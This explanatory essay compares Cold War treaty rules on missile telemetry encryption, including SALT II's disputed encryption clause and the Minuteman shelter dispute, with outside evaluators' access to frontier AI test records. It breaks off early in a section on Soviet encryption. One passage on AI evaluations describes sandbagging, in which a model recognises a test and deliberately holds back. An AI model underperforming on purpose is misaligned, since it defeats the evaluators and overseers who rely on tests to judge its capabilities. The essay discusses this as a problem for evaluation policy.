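# Evaluator access to frontier AI models: lessons from treaty rules on missile test data

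## What is missile telemetry, and what corresponds to it in an AI test?

Evaluator access is the access that an AI developer gives to outside evaluators, people or bodies it does not employ, who want to test its models or check its claims about them. The models are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The claims tend to be negative, for example that a model could not give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. An outside evaluator can check such a claim only to the extent that the developer grants access.

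The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to know what the other's missiles could do. Some of the best evidence was in telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends to its engineers during a test flight. Each side could pick up the other's signals and scramble its own. Starting in 1972, the two governments made treaty rules against concealment, which they rewrote more than once. People who now draft terms of access for AI evaluators face some of the same choices, though their setting differs in at least one basic way.

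### What a missile broadcasts

A cable links a ballistic missile to its launch pad until lift-off. After that, the designers have to rely on telemetry. Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a once-secret article for CIA readers, describes telemetry as measurements that the missile converts into electrical signals and radios to ground stations. Sensors track acceleration, engine pressure, fuel flow and much else, and each measurement has its own channel. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) cites an unnamed American official as saying that a test of an intercontinental missile uses about 50 channels.

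The designers use the stream during the flight, for instance to decide whether to destroy a missile that has gone off course, and afterwards to judge how the engines and guidance performed. This account comes from *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004), a history written for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Since the missile does not come back whole, the recording is most of what the designers have to learn from.

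Reading a recording requires an explanation of what it shows. In Brandwein's day, the control centre printed each channel as a line on a long strip of paper. Specialists supplied a key showing what each line measured and a list of calibrations for converting its height into units of pressure or temperature. Arms control negotiators later called such explanations interpretive data.

### How another state reads it

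Anyone with a good enough antenna in the right place can pick up radio signals. The United States put antennas in Turkey, in Iran and on Shemya, an Alaskan island facing the Soviet impact area on the Kamchatka peninsula. It added ships, aircraft and eventually satellites, as Bernard (2016) describes in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*. The system grew with the Soviet test programme. According to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*, the American coordinating centre recorded 48 launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles in 1964 and 108 in 1978.

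The curve of the earth hid the launch itself from most listening stations. The stations also needed the host country's permission, though not Moscow's, and the CIA lost its sites in Iran after the 1979 revolution.

The listeners also had neither the key nor the calibrations. Analysts got round this with physics, and Brandwein's account of how they did it is worth following, because it shows how much an outsider can extract from data that nobody meant to share. Every missile test measures acceleration, so one of the traces must be acceleration. A rocket with constant thrust gets lighter as it burns fuel, so it accelerates faster and faster, along a curve with a known shape:

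a (K₁ − t) = K₂

Here a is acceleration and t is time. K₁ is the starting weight of the rocket stage divided by the rate at which it burns propellant (fuel and oxidiser together), and K₂ is the thrust divided by that rate. A trace that fits the curve is probably acceleration. A second trace whose jitters match the first trace's is probably the pressure in the thrust chamber, because that pressure produces the thrust. Engine shutdown helps identify other traces, since the pressures in the feed pipes collapse in well under a second, while the heavy turbine that drives the pumps takes four to eight seconds to stop.

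Even without a scale, the acceleration trace yields ratios. In Brandwein's worked example, the second stage burns for 145 seconds and shuts down 250 seconds into the flight. If the analyst extends the curve past shutdown, it reaches infinity at 308 seconds, when the rocket would have burned away its entire weight. The 58 seconds between shutdown and that point represent the weight that was left, payload plus empty stage, and the 145 seconds represent the propellant burned. The remaining weight was therefore 0.4 times that of the propellant, which sets an upper limit on the payload.

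Absolute values were harder to get. Occasionally, unusual atmospheric conditions let a distant station receive the missile's signal while it was still on the pad. The accelerometer must have been reading exactly one g then, so analysts could use that reading to set the scale for the whole flight. Brandwein also warned that one wrong identification would cause errors in every later conclusion that relied on it.

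According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, telemetry gave outsiders information about a missile's launch weight, its burning time, the number of times it manoeuvred to release warheads, and its throw-weight, which is the weight it can send towards its targets.

### What encryption does

When the sender encrypts telemetry, a listener can still record the broadcast, but the values are scrambled with a secret key, so the analyst has no curve to compare with the physics. Robinson's official said that Soviet engineers used a one-time code, which made the data almost impossible to decipher.

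A tester can also encrypt some channels and leave the rest in clear, which causes disputes because the listener cannot tell what an encrypted channel contains. The official gave the example of fuel-flow data, without which, he said, range, throw-weight and launch weight would all be hard to determine. He was speaking during a political fight over the SALT II treaty, whose clause on encryption was itself in dispute, and he may have overstated the loss. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), an Ohio State University paper that was much more confident about verification, called fuel-flow data "one way" of calculating those three figures and described radars and infrared sensors that tracked the same flights.

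Cruder methods mentioned by the Congressional Research Service include jamming, beaming the signal so narrowly that only the intended station receives it, and storing the data in a capsule. Robinson reported that Soviet engineers were developing a "tape bucket", a capsule that the missile ejects in flight and that parachutes down with the recording inside. Recovering the tape would let testers get the data without broadcasting it.

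The United States, like the Soviet Union, was tempted to encrypt its missile telemetry. In *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*, Brandwein was "really worried" that the US Air Force would do so, and wanted someone to get it to change its plans.

### National technical means

Diplomats used the term "national technical means" for the listening posts, satellites and radars with which each state checked the other's compliance from outside its territory. The vagueness was useful because both governments kept their spy satellites secret. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes the term as a euphemism that both could accept, and Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, noted that neither had ever officially discussed what it covered.

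Cold War treaties relied on these means mainly because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. Perry recounts that the United States asked for some form of on-site inspection from 1946 to 1970, and the Soviet Union usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was only an excuse for espionage. In 1970 it ruled out the idea. Another reason for the refusal, according to the journalist John Newhouse, whom Perry quotes, was that the United States concealed so little that Soviet inspectors would have gained little by visiting.

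By then Washington thought it could manage without. Its photographic satellites were good enough for a 1968 intelligence report to state flatly that the Soviet Union had built no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. But that confidence may have exceeded what the satellites could do. The Space Review found declassified papers showing that officers at the agency that ran them wanted to "temper the optimism" of the negotiators.

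Photographs are good for counting missile silos but much less good for showing what a missile can do. To learn that, observers had to monitor flight tests. The Mershon Center's paper adds that a state cannot deploy a complex weapon without long and highly visible testing, so anyone who can watch the tests gets years of warning.

### What an AI test leaves behind

AI developers depend on testing at least as much as missile designers do. Training a model means adjusting a vast set of numbers until the system handles its training data well, and nobody can read the model's abilities from those numbers the way an engineer reads a blueprint. Testers therefore give the model tasks, such as answering virology questions or breaking into a computer system, often with tools to work with, and mark the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside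 organisations tested GPT-5's ability to work on its own for long stretches, deceive, plan laboratory work and mount cyberattacks.

The score is the least detailed record of an AI test. The underlying transcripts each contain everything from one run: the inputs, the model's reasoning, its tool use and its outputs. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes before it answers. It is raw if nobody has summarised or filtered it.

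Other records come from outside the test session. Checkpoints are versions of the model saved at particular points in training. They have no counterpart in rocketry, because a tester can run a checkpoint repeatedly, while a missile flies only once. Monitoring records come from software that monitors a model's inputs, outputs or reasoning, and they show what the software flagged and how often it was wrong. Training logs are the developer's running record of how it made the model.

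Interpretive data also matters in AI tests. A score means little to a reader who does not know which instructions and tools the model had, or whether its safety filters were on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps, can change performance a good deal while the model stays the same.

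### A claim and the evidence for it

Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and cites a low test score. The claim covers every attempt anyone might make, but the evidence is a limited number of attempts by particular people. The score could be low for several reasons. The model may lack the knowledge. It may have the knowledge but refuse to use it, in which case the score measures refusal training that a determined user might get around. The testers may have prompted it badly or run out of time. Or the model may have recognised the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging.

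The score looks the same in all these cases, but the transcripts, the chain of thought and the results of a second run without safeguards often differ. For this reason, OpenAI let outside testers in biology and cybersecurity try its models both with and without safety measures, and it gave several organisations the chain of thought so that they could look for sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues add that some developers report only results obtained with safeguards in place, which can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once somebody defeats them. Even a complete set of records shows only that the model did not do the task under these conditions and with this much effort from the testers, not that it cannot do it.

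The developer holds most of that evidence, including the checkpoints, training logs, monitoring records and transcripts of its own tests. An outside evaluator has the transcripts of its own runs, and its contract may restrict what it can publish. For the rest, it often has to take the developer's word. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement was useful, but it was itself a claim, and the evidence for it stayed inside the company.

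Outsiders can sometimes examine the evidence from a test without running one themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained copies of it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could repeat this experiment, so OpenAI gave outside assessors records of the runs and details of the method, and changed the procedure after their comments.

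### The two kinds of test side by side

| | Missile flight test | Frontier model test |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The state that builds the missile | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Tested object | A missile, which flies once | A model or checkpoint, which testers can run again |
| Test data | Telemetry channels, with their key and calibrations | Scores, transcripts, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, monitoring records and training logs, with the test settings |
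| Outside reader | The rival state, using national technical means | An outside evaluator, using the access it has received |
| Ways to hide | Encrypting, jamming, narrow beaming, recording on board | Withholding records, filtering the chain of thought, supplying a different version of the model, reporting only favourable runs |

The bottom two rows show the main difference. A state could collect another state's missile telemetry without permission. When a Soviet missile radioed its measurements home, the signals could also be picked up in Turkey and Alaska, and the Soviet Union had to take extra steps to prevent that. A model tested on its developer's own servers broadcasts nothing, so outsiders get no data unless the developer provides it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues described what evaluators did get as limited and often impossible to verify.

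The closest equivalent to intercepting telemetry uninvited is questioning the public version of a model after release, which anyone can do. This comes too late to influence the decision to release, and Charnock and colleagues note that the public version's guardrails can hide the model's capabilities. Evaluators may not know that a checkpoint exists if they never receive it, whereas American analysts who found an encrypted channel at least knew it was there.

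## What does a promise not to interfere with verification cover?

On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The ABM Treaty (1972) limited anti-ballistic missile systems, which defend against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles for five years.

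Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement used the same three paragraphs to leave checking to national technical means. The SALT II treaty (1979) repeated those paragraphs in its Article XV and added notes on how to read them. SALT II never formally took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two governments promised to observe it anyway, but President Reagan ended that arrangement in 1986.

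### The three paragraphs

Under paragraph 1, each side "shall use" the national technical means at its disposal to check compliance, in a way that fits generally recognised principles of international law. In practice this worked as a permission, because both governments were already photographing each other from orbit and each now accepted in writing that the other could legitimately use satellites to check compliance. The reference to international law set a limit, since it would be hard to argue that this permission covered a spy plane crossing another country's territory without consent.

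Paragraph 2 forbids interference with those means. In its letter submitting the agreements to Nixon, the State Department (1972) gave the example of a satellite in orbit and read the ban as covering intentional interference. Intent can be hard to judge from a distance. In October and November 1975, for example, an American early-warning satellite detected several events on Soviet territory that might have been lasers aimed at it. According to the Pentagon paper attached to James Connor's White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (1976), the likely cause was large fires along broken gas pipelines.

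Paragraph 3 forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". To establish a breach, a government has to show that the measure was deliberate and that it impeded verification of something the agreement limited. The Interim Agreement limited launchers but put few limits on the missiles inside them, so a government could hide a good deal about a missile's performance without breaching the agreement. The State Department applied this test to telemetry in a July 1979 report, printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). In the department's view, encoding telemetry would have breached the Interim Agreement if it impeded verification, but it had not done so.

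The same paragraph ends with an exemption: the ban "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. This was sensible, because neither side was going to move its factories outdoors, but it made the legality of a cover depend on what a yard had done before May 1972, which the other side could judge only from what its own satellites had recorded. SALT II used the word "current" again in 1979, which arguably exempted any practices either side had adopted in the meantime. Flight testing is not on the list of exempt activities, so the exemption did not protect an established practice of hiding tests.

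### What makes concealment deliberate

The 1972 agreements did not define "deliberate", but SALT II did: deliberate concealment measures are those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". The definition limits the term to measures whose purpose is to hinder verification, even though its wording looks circular. Choosing to put up a cover is therefore not enough. For example, a crew that stretches a tarpaulin over a silo to keep rain off wet concrete covers the silo on purpose, but not in order to hide it.

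A satellite photograph can show a tarpaulin but not why it was put there, so a government accused of concealment can usually offer an innocent explanation. To disprove that explanation, the accuser may need evidence from inside the government, such as an intercepted order, and using that evidence could expose its source.

Other notes to Article XV adjusted the scope of the ban. One confirmed that the ban covered testing, including attempts to hide which missile belonged with which launcher. Another, on encrypted telemetry, became the most disputed. A third allowed tests of penetration aids, such as decoys, that help warheads get past defences. These needed an exception because their purpose is to deceive radar.

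Some of the remaining vagueness was intentional. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled compliance questions with the Soviet Union until 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had been "smart" not to define the term precisely. A precise limit shows the other side what to design around. Listing the telemetry channels that Washington needed would also have revealed which ones it could read. Graybeal thought a vague ban left the United States freer to challenge whatever worried it. His argument is stronger for raising complaints than for winning them, because an accused government can use the same vagueness in its defence.

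### A right to look, but not to receive

All three paragraphs concern instruments that the observing state already owns. They give it no right to enter a building, have a roof opened, or receive a recording or the data needed to interpret one. They also do not entitle it to a replacement for any instruments it loses. When the CIA's listening posts in Iran closed in 1979, the Soviet Union did not owe the United States a substitute.

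Article XIII of the ABM Treaty comes closest to a duty to inform. It has the two sides share information about their compliance "on a voluntary basis", so the government that holds the information decides what to share.

A promise not to interfere would be worth much less for AI models than it was for missiles, because AI models don't broadcast test data as missiles did. A developer could promise not to sue evaluators, punish employees who talk to them, or obstruct anyone who tests its public model, and could keep all of these promises without handing over any checkpoints, training logs or internal transcripts.

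### The Standing Consultative Commission

Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the two governments set up in December 1972. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, and the commissioners took turns chairing the meetings. The Commission had no neutral member or judge, so it could settle a question only if both sides agreed. On the American side, intelligence and policy officials prepared each case, and the president decided whether to raise it.

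The Standing Consultative Commission could consider "related situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as breaches, so a government could ask a question without making an accusation. The ABM Treaty also assigned it cases of unintended interference with national technical means, and SALT II added the unintended impeding of verification. This partly made up for the difficulty of proving intent. A government that could not show why the other side had put up a cover could still complain that the cover blocked its view. The other side had to discuss the matter, though nothing obliged it to remove the cover.

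A case from 1973 shows the usual course of a complaint. American analysts noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design, which would have broken the Interim Agreement if they were meant for missiles. Soviet officials replied that the silos were launch-control posts. The United States had to confirm this itself and could not do so at first, so it kept watching, raised the matter in the Commission in early 1975 and closed it two years later, once it was satisfied that the explanation was true.

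Sometimes the prospect of a complaint was enough to prompt an admission. In 1976, before the United States had raised the issue, the Soviet Union acknowledged that it had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers.

### The shelters over the Minuteman silos

The first long dispute about concealment was over an American practice. Since 1962, the United States had placed shelters over its Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather off during construction and modernisation. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet, but in 1973, when crews began to harden the silos against attack, they switched to prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve of these larger shelters stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. According to the Pentagon paper in Connor's memorandum, they kept conditions suitable for curing concrete and for some of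 the welding.

The Soviet Union objected through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the Commission in January 1975, arguing that the shelters were deliberate concealment. The United States answered that they were only for protection from the weather. Both statements could be true, since the Soviet objection described the shelters' effect and the American answer described their purpose. The exemption for existing practice did not clearly settle the matter either, because the United States had always used shelters but never such large ones.

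In early 1977, after both governments had confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. It maintained that it had complied all along. The Soviet side said that the smaller shelters still impeded verification. In November 1978, during the SALT II talks, it linked them to another problem, distinguishing silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979.

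SALT II, signed the next month, has a note to Article XV that bans shelters over intercontinental missile silos if they impede verification. The note applies "in addition to" the general ban on concealment and does not contain the word "deliberate". After about six years of argument over what the shelters were for, the negotiators had written a rule that applied regardless of a shelter's purpose, but only to shelters over these silos. Graybeal, who had received the Soviet complaint about the shelters, called it the only "real and legitimate" one that the Soviet Union had raised.

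### Soviet concealment in the mid-1970s

The United States had watched Soviet efforts to conceal strategic weapons since the 1960s, and those efforts increased substantially in 1974. American officials did not think the concealment had yet stopped them from verifying the agreements, but they worried about where it would lead and raised it in a special session of the Commission that opened in January 1975.

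They complained of an "expanding pattern" of concealment and gave three examples: activity at missile test ranges, which they connected with a new mobile missile; a cover over equipment at a range for testing missile defences; and covers over sections of submarine hull in shipyards. The Soviet side denied any expanding pattern and denied that any of the examples broke the agreements. It defended the submarine covers by citing past practice and pointing out that American shipyards also used covers extensively.

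In April 1975 the United States stopped raising the issue, after its analysts had concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that concealment no longer seemed to be growing. It is hard to say how much the complaint contributed, but at best it stopped concealment from growing. In its findings on SALT II, the Senate Intelligence Committee still expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment and deception.

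In early 1977, American observers saw a large net over a missile launcher that Soviet crews were converting at a test range. The United States argued that the net could stop it from checking compliance with the Interim Agreement's limits on enlarging silos. The Soviet Union replied that the agreement did not apply to this activity, but later removed the net. As with the American shelters, the accused side changed its practice without conceding that it had to.

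### What secrecy gained and cost

That kind of retreat is easier in private. The Commission's rules required closed proceedings, and neither side could publish them without the consent of both commissioners. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the senators that the word "cheating" came up in the meetings and that the Soviet side would tolerate it there but not in public. Graybeal added that the two sides could clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that there had been a violation and that the agreements were failing. Privacy also helped each side protect its intelligence sources.

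These judgments come from the men who ran the American side of the Commission, who gave them at a hearing while the Senate was considering SALT II. Buchheim told the committee in writing that in every case the Soviet practice had stopped or later information had removed the concern. The SS-19 missile does not fit that description very well. It had about one and a half times the volume of the missile it followed, and the United States had declared in 1972 that it would count such a missile as "heavy". The Soviet Union had never agreed to that definition and deployed the missile anyway. The Commission deferred the matter to the SALT II talks, where the United States accepted the SS-19 as the upper limit for a light missile.

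Outsiders could not easily check the officials' assurances. Six congressional committees received the Commission's understandings, but not its minutes. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, accused the Soviet Union of flagrant violations in *Reader's Digest*. Graybeal thought that Laird had exaggerated, but the public had little evidence to weigh against the charge. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that people were "left hanging" and were more likely to believe a specific accusation than a general denial. In its 1976 paper, the Pentagon had similarly conceded that restricting the facts might have fed rumours and been "somewhat self-defeating".

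When the United States published an account of the compliance disputes in February 1978, the Soviet side protested that this broke the promise of privacy. Public accusations kept growing. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, describes the Commission as particularly active under Carter but heavily downplayed during Reagan's first term, when press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder.

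## Why did SALT II both permit and forbid encryption?

SALT II's rule on telemetry is a note to Article XV called the Second Common Understanding. It permits each side to encrypt telemetry from its missile tests but forbids encryption that impedes verification. The United States initially sought a complete ban, and Soviet negotiators at first refused even a partial one. The two governments settled the core of the wording in three days of talks in December 1978.

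### From a full ban to a milder offer

Accounts differ on when Soviet encryption began. Kaiser (1979), in *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, reported that Soviet engineers did not encrypt their telemetry until 29 July 1978, when they tested a warhead for the SS-18, their largest modern missile. But Robinson wrote that the United States had earlier complained about encryption in the Standing Consultative Commission and that the Soviet side then stopped. Declassified records fit Robinson's account better, because they show that Washington was already working on a ban a year before the July test.

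By then the United States needed more from telemetry than it had in 1972, because SALT II was going to limit new types of missile as well as launchers. To enforce the limit on new types, each side would have to tell whether a missile in a test differed from earlier ones. In June 1977 the US government had not yet decided what "new" meant. According to the summary of a meeting of the Special Coordinating Committee (1977), a White House group of senior officials, Defense Secretary Harold Brown asked whether changing only a missile's "front end" would make it new.

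By early July the group had chosen a very restrictive definition to propose, under which a new booster, a different payload or a change in guidance would each make a missile count as new. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows that the group also decided to push for a ban on "all forms of telemetry denial". The ban would cover both encryption and encapsulation, which means putting the data in a capsule. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reserved judgement on whether to propose the ban to the Soviets yet.

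The definition was still unsettled a year later. On 12 July 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that limits on new and modernised missiles were among the most important issues left, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The encrypted SS-18 test took place seventeen days later. The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979) describes the test as the point when encoding became a serious issue in the negotiations.

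In October Vance took a modest proposal to Moscow for a written understanding on which test data the two sides could encrypt. Beecher (1978), in *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating*, reported that the Soviet side turned it down and that Turner then called for a total ban. Turner also cautioned the White House that without a ban he would have to warn the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. Some government officials told The New York Times that he had exaggerated the importance of the data and set back the chances of a treaty.

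### Geneva, December 1978

In his *Letter From President Carter to Secretary of State Vance*, Carter was flexible on cruise missiles and on procedures for dismantling weapons, but emphasised that the Soviet government should meet American concerns on telemetry by accepting the American draft.

Vance and Gromyko discussed the subject in Geneva on 21 December. According to Vance, Gromyko said the two sides could agree on a principle banning any denial of telemetry that impeded verification. The Soviet Union tested another SS-18 with encrypted telemetry the same day.

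The next morning they argued over how to phrase the principle. The Soviet draft used the word "provided", apparently to attach a condition to a freedom to encrypt, while the American draft stated a ban. Gromyko insisted that "provided" created a real obligation and said the Standing Consultative Commission could consider disputes over it. But *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) reports that Gromyko had not withdrawn an earlier Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. If that claim was right, encrypting telemetry could never impede verification, so the Soviet Union could accept the obligation without giving anything up. Vance therefore wanted Gromyko to acknowledge that denying telemetry could impede verification.

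On 23 December, in a meeting held largely without interpreters, Vance told Gromyko that the practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. According to *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), Gromyko "did not contradict" this and said he would recommend a modified text to the Politburo. This was weak support for an important interpretation, because Gromyko had not said he agreed and the State Department's historians later found no other record of the meeting.

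In January 1979, Washington tried to strengthen its reading of the new provision by telling Moscow that it would ban encoding like that of 21 December. The New York Times reported at the end of the month that Moscow had not replied. Officials told Kaiser that the Soviet side finally accepted the American position in April. As the officials described it, the treaty would prohibit encoding messages about a new or modified missile.

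### The rule, clause by clause

The note in the SALT II treaty first allows each side to use "various methods of transmitting telemetric information" during tests, expressly including encryption. Encrypting a signal is therefore not a breach in itself. Under a full ban, a side that intercepted an encrypted signal would already have had most of the evidence it needed to prove a violation.

The exception comes next and applies "in accordance with" Article XV's general ban on deliberate concealment. The tester's purpose therefore still matters, whereas it no longer mattered for silo shelters.

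The exception forbids "deliberate denial of telemetric information". Encryption is always intentional, so if "deliberate" only means intentional, every encrypted test would count as deliberate. But SALT II defines deliberate concealment measures as those meant to hinder verification, and a tester could argue that "deliberate denial" has the same narrow meaning. The tester could then say that it encrypted a channel to keep the missile's accuracy secret from a military rival, and that any harm to verification was a side effect. According to Robinson, Soviet negotiators did say they should be free to encrypt data on accuracy.

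The words "such as" make encryption one example of denial among others, so the signed text arguably covers a tape capsule that replaces a broadcast. Robinson's officials thought the April 1979 draft did not specifically exclude the capsule. A tester could still reply that it had denied nothing, since the treaty gives the other side no right to a broadcast.

Finally, the denial must be one that "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The missing data must bear on something the treaty limits, and losing it must make checking harder. "Impedes" is weaker than "prevents", so the United States did not have to show that it could no longer check at all. But the text does not specify how much harder checking must be. If radar can supply a rougher estimate of the same quantity, the tester may argue that verification is still possible and the listener that it has become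 worse. Only the listener knows how good its other sources are, and it would have to reveal something about them to prove its point.

The country testing a missile knows why it encrypted the data, and the country monitoring the test knows what information it lost, but neither has much reason to tell the other. Gromyko proposed that the Commission handle such disputes, but it could not overrule either country.

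A similar rule for AI would let a developer filter a model's chain of thought except where this impeded an evaluator's checks. The developer would know why it had removed a passage, and might have a good reason, such as protecting a trade secret, but the evaluator would have few other sources for estimating what was missing.

### How much one channel can matter

SALT II's limit on new missiles shows why small losses of data could matter. Article IV let each side test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental missile, and it had to be light. A missile counted as new if it differed from those tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or in the type of propellant, liquid or solid, used in any stage. It also counted as new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%.

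Photographs can help with length and diameter, but outsiders have to work out throw-weight from the way the missile flies. Here is an invented example. A missile is above the atmosphere, and its last stage has almost run out of propellant. The engine produces a thrust of 200 kilonewtons (kN), and the accelerometer reads 80 metres per second squared (m/s²). An accelerometer does not register gravity, so its reading multiplied by the mass gives the thrust:

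total mass = 200,000 N ÷ 80 m/s² = 2,500 kg

If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kg, the throw-weight is the remaining 1,500 kg.

Now suppose the tester encrypts the acceleration channel. Analysts estimate the acceleration from radar tracking instead, and their figure for the total mass is off by 5%, or 125 kg. They still subtract 1,000 kg for the empty stage, so their throw-weight figure is also off by 125 kg.

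| Estimate of total mass | Total mass | Throw-weight | Apparent change in throw-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,500 kg | 1,500 kg | None |
| 5% too high | 2,625 kg | 1,625 kg | +8.3% |
| 5% too low | 2,375 kg | 1,375 kg | −8.3% |

The treaty's threshold for this missile would be 75 kg. To keep their error within it, analysts would need to know the total mass to within 3%, even if they knew the thrust and the weight of the empty stage exactly. A 5% error in the empty stage's weight could add another 50 kg of error. With errors of this size, analysts could mistake an old missile for a new type, or a missile with 8% more throw-weight for the old one.

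The analysts also need a weight for the old missile. SALT II did not supply one, because the accompanying data base listed numbers of launchers and bombers, not missile weights. If analysts made the same error about both missiles, much of it would cancel out when they compared the two. That would be less likely if the data from the old tests had been unencrypted and the data from the new ones were encrypted.

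Exceptions in Article IV made the comparison even harder. A missile could lose more than 5% of its throw-weight without becoming a new type if it carried fewer warheads or decoys than the maximum its owner had tested on that type. Analysts could therefore learn little from an apparent drop unless they knew what the missile was carrying. For the one new type that each side could build, the limits tightened over time. Over the last twelve of the first 25 launches, or the last twelve before deployment if deployment came sooner, throw-weight could vary by up to 10% between launches. After that, it had to stay within 5% of an established value.

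Whether an 8% uncertainty impedes verification depends on which violations verification is meant to catch. It clearly does if the aim is to enforce the 5% rule, but the Carter administration defended the treaty by a looser standard. In hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, explained that he had withheld judgement on the treaty partly because the United States had lost its listening posts in Iran. Briefings in Washington then satisfied him that the Soviet Union could not commit a "militarily significant" violation without being detected. By that standard, a missile a few per cent over the limit might not matter much. Critics thought the administration had loosened the standard for verification. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, complained in Robinson's article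 that officials had changed the definition of verification in the manner of Orwell's "newspeak".

American statements about the SS-18 tests were also inconsistent. In December Vance told Gromyko that the July practice would impede verification, and in January Washington used the December test as an example of what the treaty would ban. In April the Soviet Union ran a similar test, again with coded telemetry. John Lofton, a conservative journalist, said 29 of 31 channels were in code. This time officials told Kaiser that the United States did not care whether the Soviet Union encoded data from an old system like this SS-18 "for the next 10 years", because only new or modified missiles mattered.

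These positions are consistent if the earlier complaints were about the method of encoding and what it would hide on a new missile. But then someone has to determine which missile is being tested. The officials said that listening devices and satellites could identify a familiar test even if some of the telemetry was encoded. A Senate aide who opposed the treaty doubted this, because the code might hide the measurements that identified the missile. The officials' claim is plausible for a missile that analysts have watched many times, but less so for a modified version that differs from it by 6%.

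### The case for a full ban

Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, thought the December compromise was worthless. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an oral history, he summed up the earlier American position as "No encryption, period." He said the result was a "Catch 22" because the Soviet side promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, but then refused to include the provisions that the United States wanted. Rowny decided that he could not support such a treaty, but Vance and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs persuaded him to keep working on it rather than resign during the talks.

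Rowny went too far in calling the exercise "meaningless". Besides throw-weight and launch-weight, Article IV limits the number of warheads on a missile and the number of manoeuvres for releasing them during a test, and telemetry helped to check all of these. But he was right that a tester could hide whatever the treaty left out. In 1977 Washington had wanted a missile with changed guidance to count as new, but the signed definition does not mention guidance. This made it much easier to encrypt accuracy data legally. Rowny considered this a serious loss, because he worried that Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate and carrying more warheads while the negotiators counted launchers. One of Robinson's officials said that the United States had a secret way of measuring accuracy without telemetry, so the loss to American intelligence may have been smaller.

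Under a full ban, the United States would not have had to prove what a channel contained or why the tester had encrypted it. The ban would have needed to cover capsules too, as the 1977 proposal did, or testers could have stopped broadcasting and used capsules instead. It would also have bound American testers, who had their own interest in encryption, as Brandwein's worry about the US Air Force's plans shows. Above all, the Soviet Union had refused a milder rule in October, so insisting on a ban might have meant no treaty.

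The October proposal, a written understanding on which data the two sides could scramble, might have removed much of the doubt without a ban. The signed text contains no such understanding, and some officials told The New York Times that this could let Moscow go on withholding key information about new missiles. But a detailed list would have revealed which channels the United States could read.

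## Did Soviet encryption break the rule, and why was that never settled?

On 23 January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating SALT II's rule on telemetry. His administration repeated the charge in 1985, and it became one of the grounds for abandoning the treaty in 1986. Soviet officials denied the charge. It was probably right, but the United States could not prove it without revealing how well it could monitor Soviet missiles, and no outside body had the power to rule on the dispute.

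### What Soviet engineers encrypted

Soviet encryption began before SALT II existed. In June 1978, a month before the SS-18 test that alarmed American negotiators, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* discussed a charge that Soviet engineers had encrypted data from the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile. American analysts decoded the telemetry and came to believe that the missile had carried about 2,000 pounds of ballast, and that it would have intercontinental range if fuel replaced the ballast.

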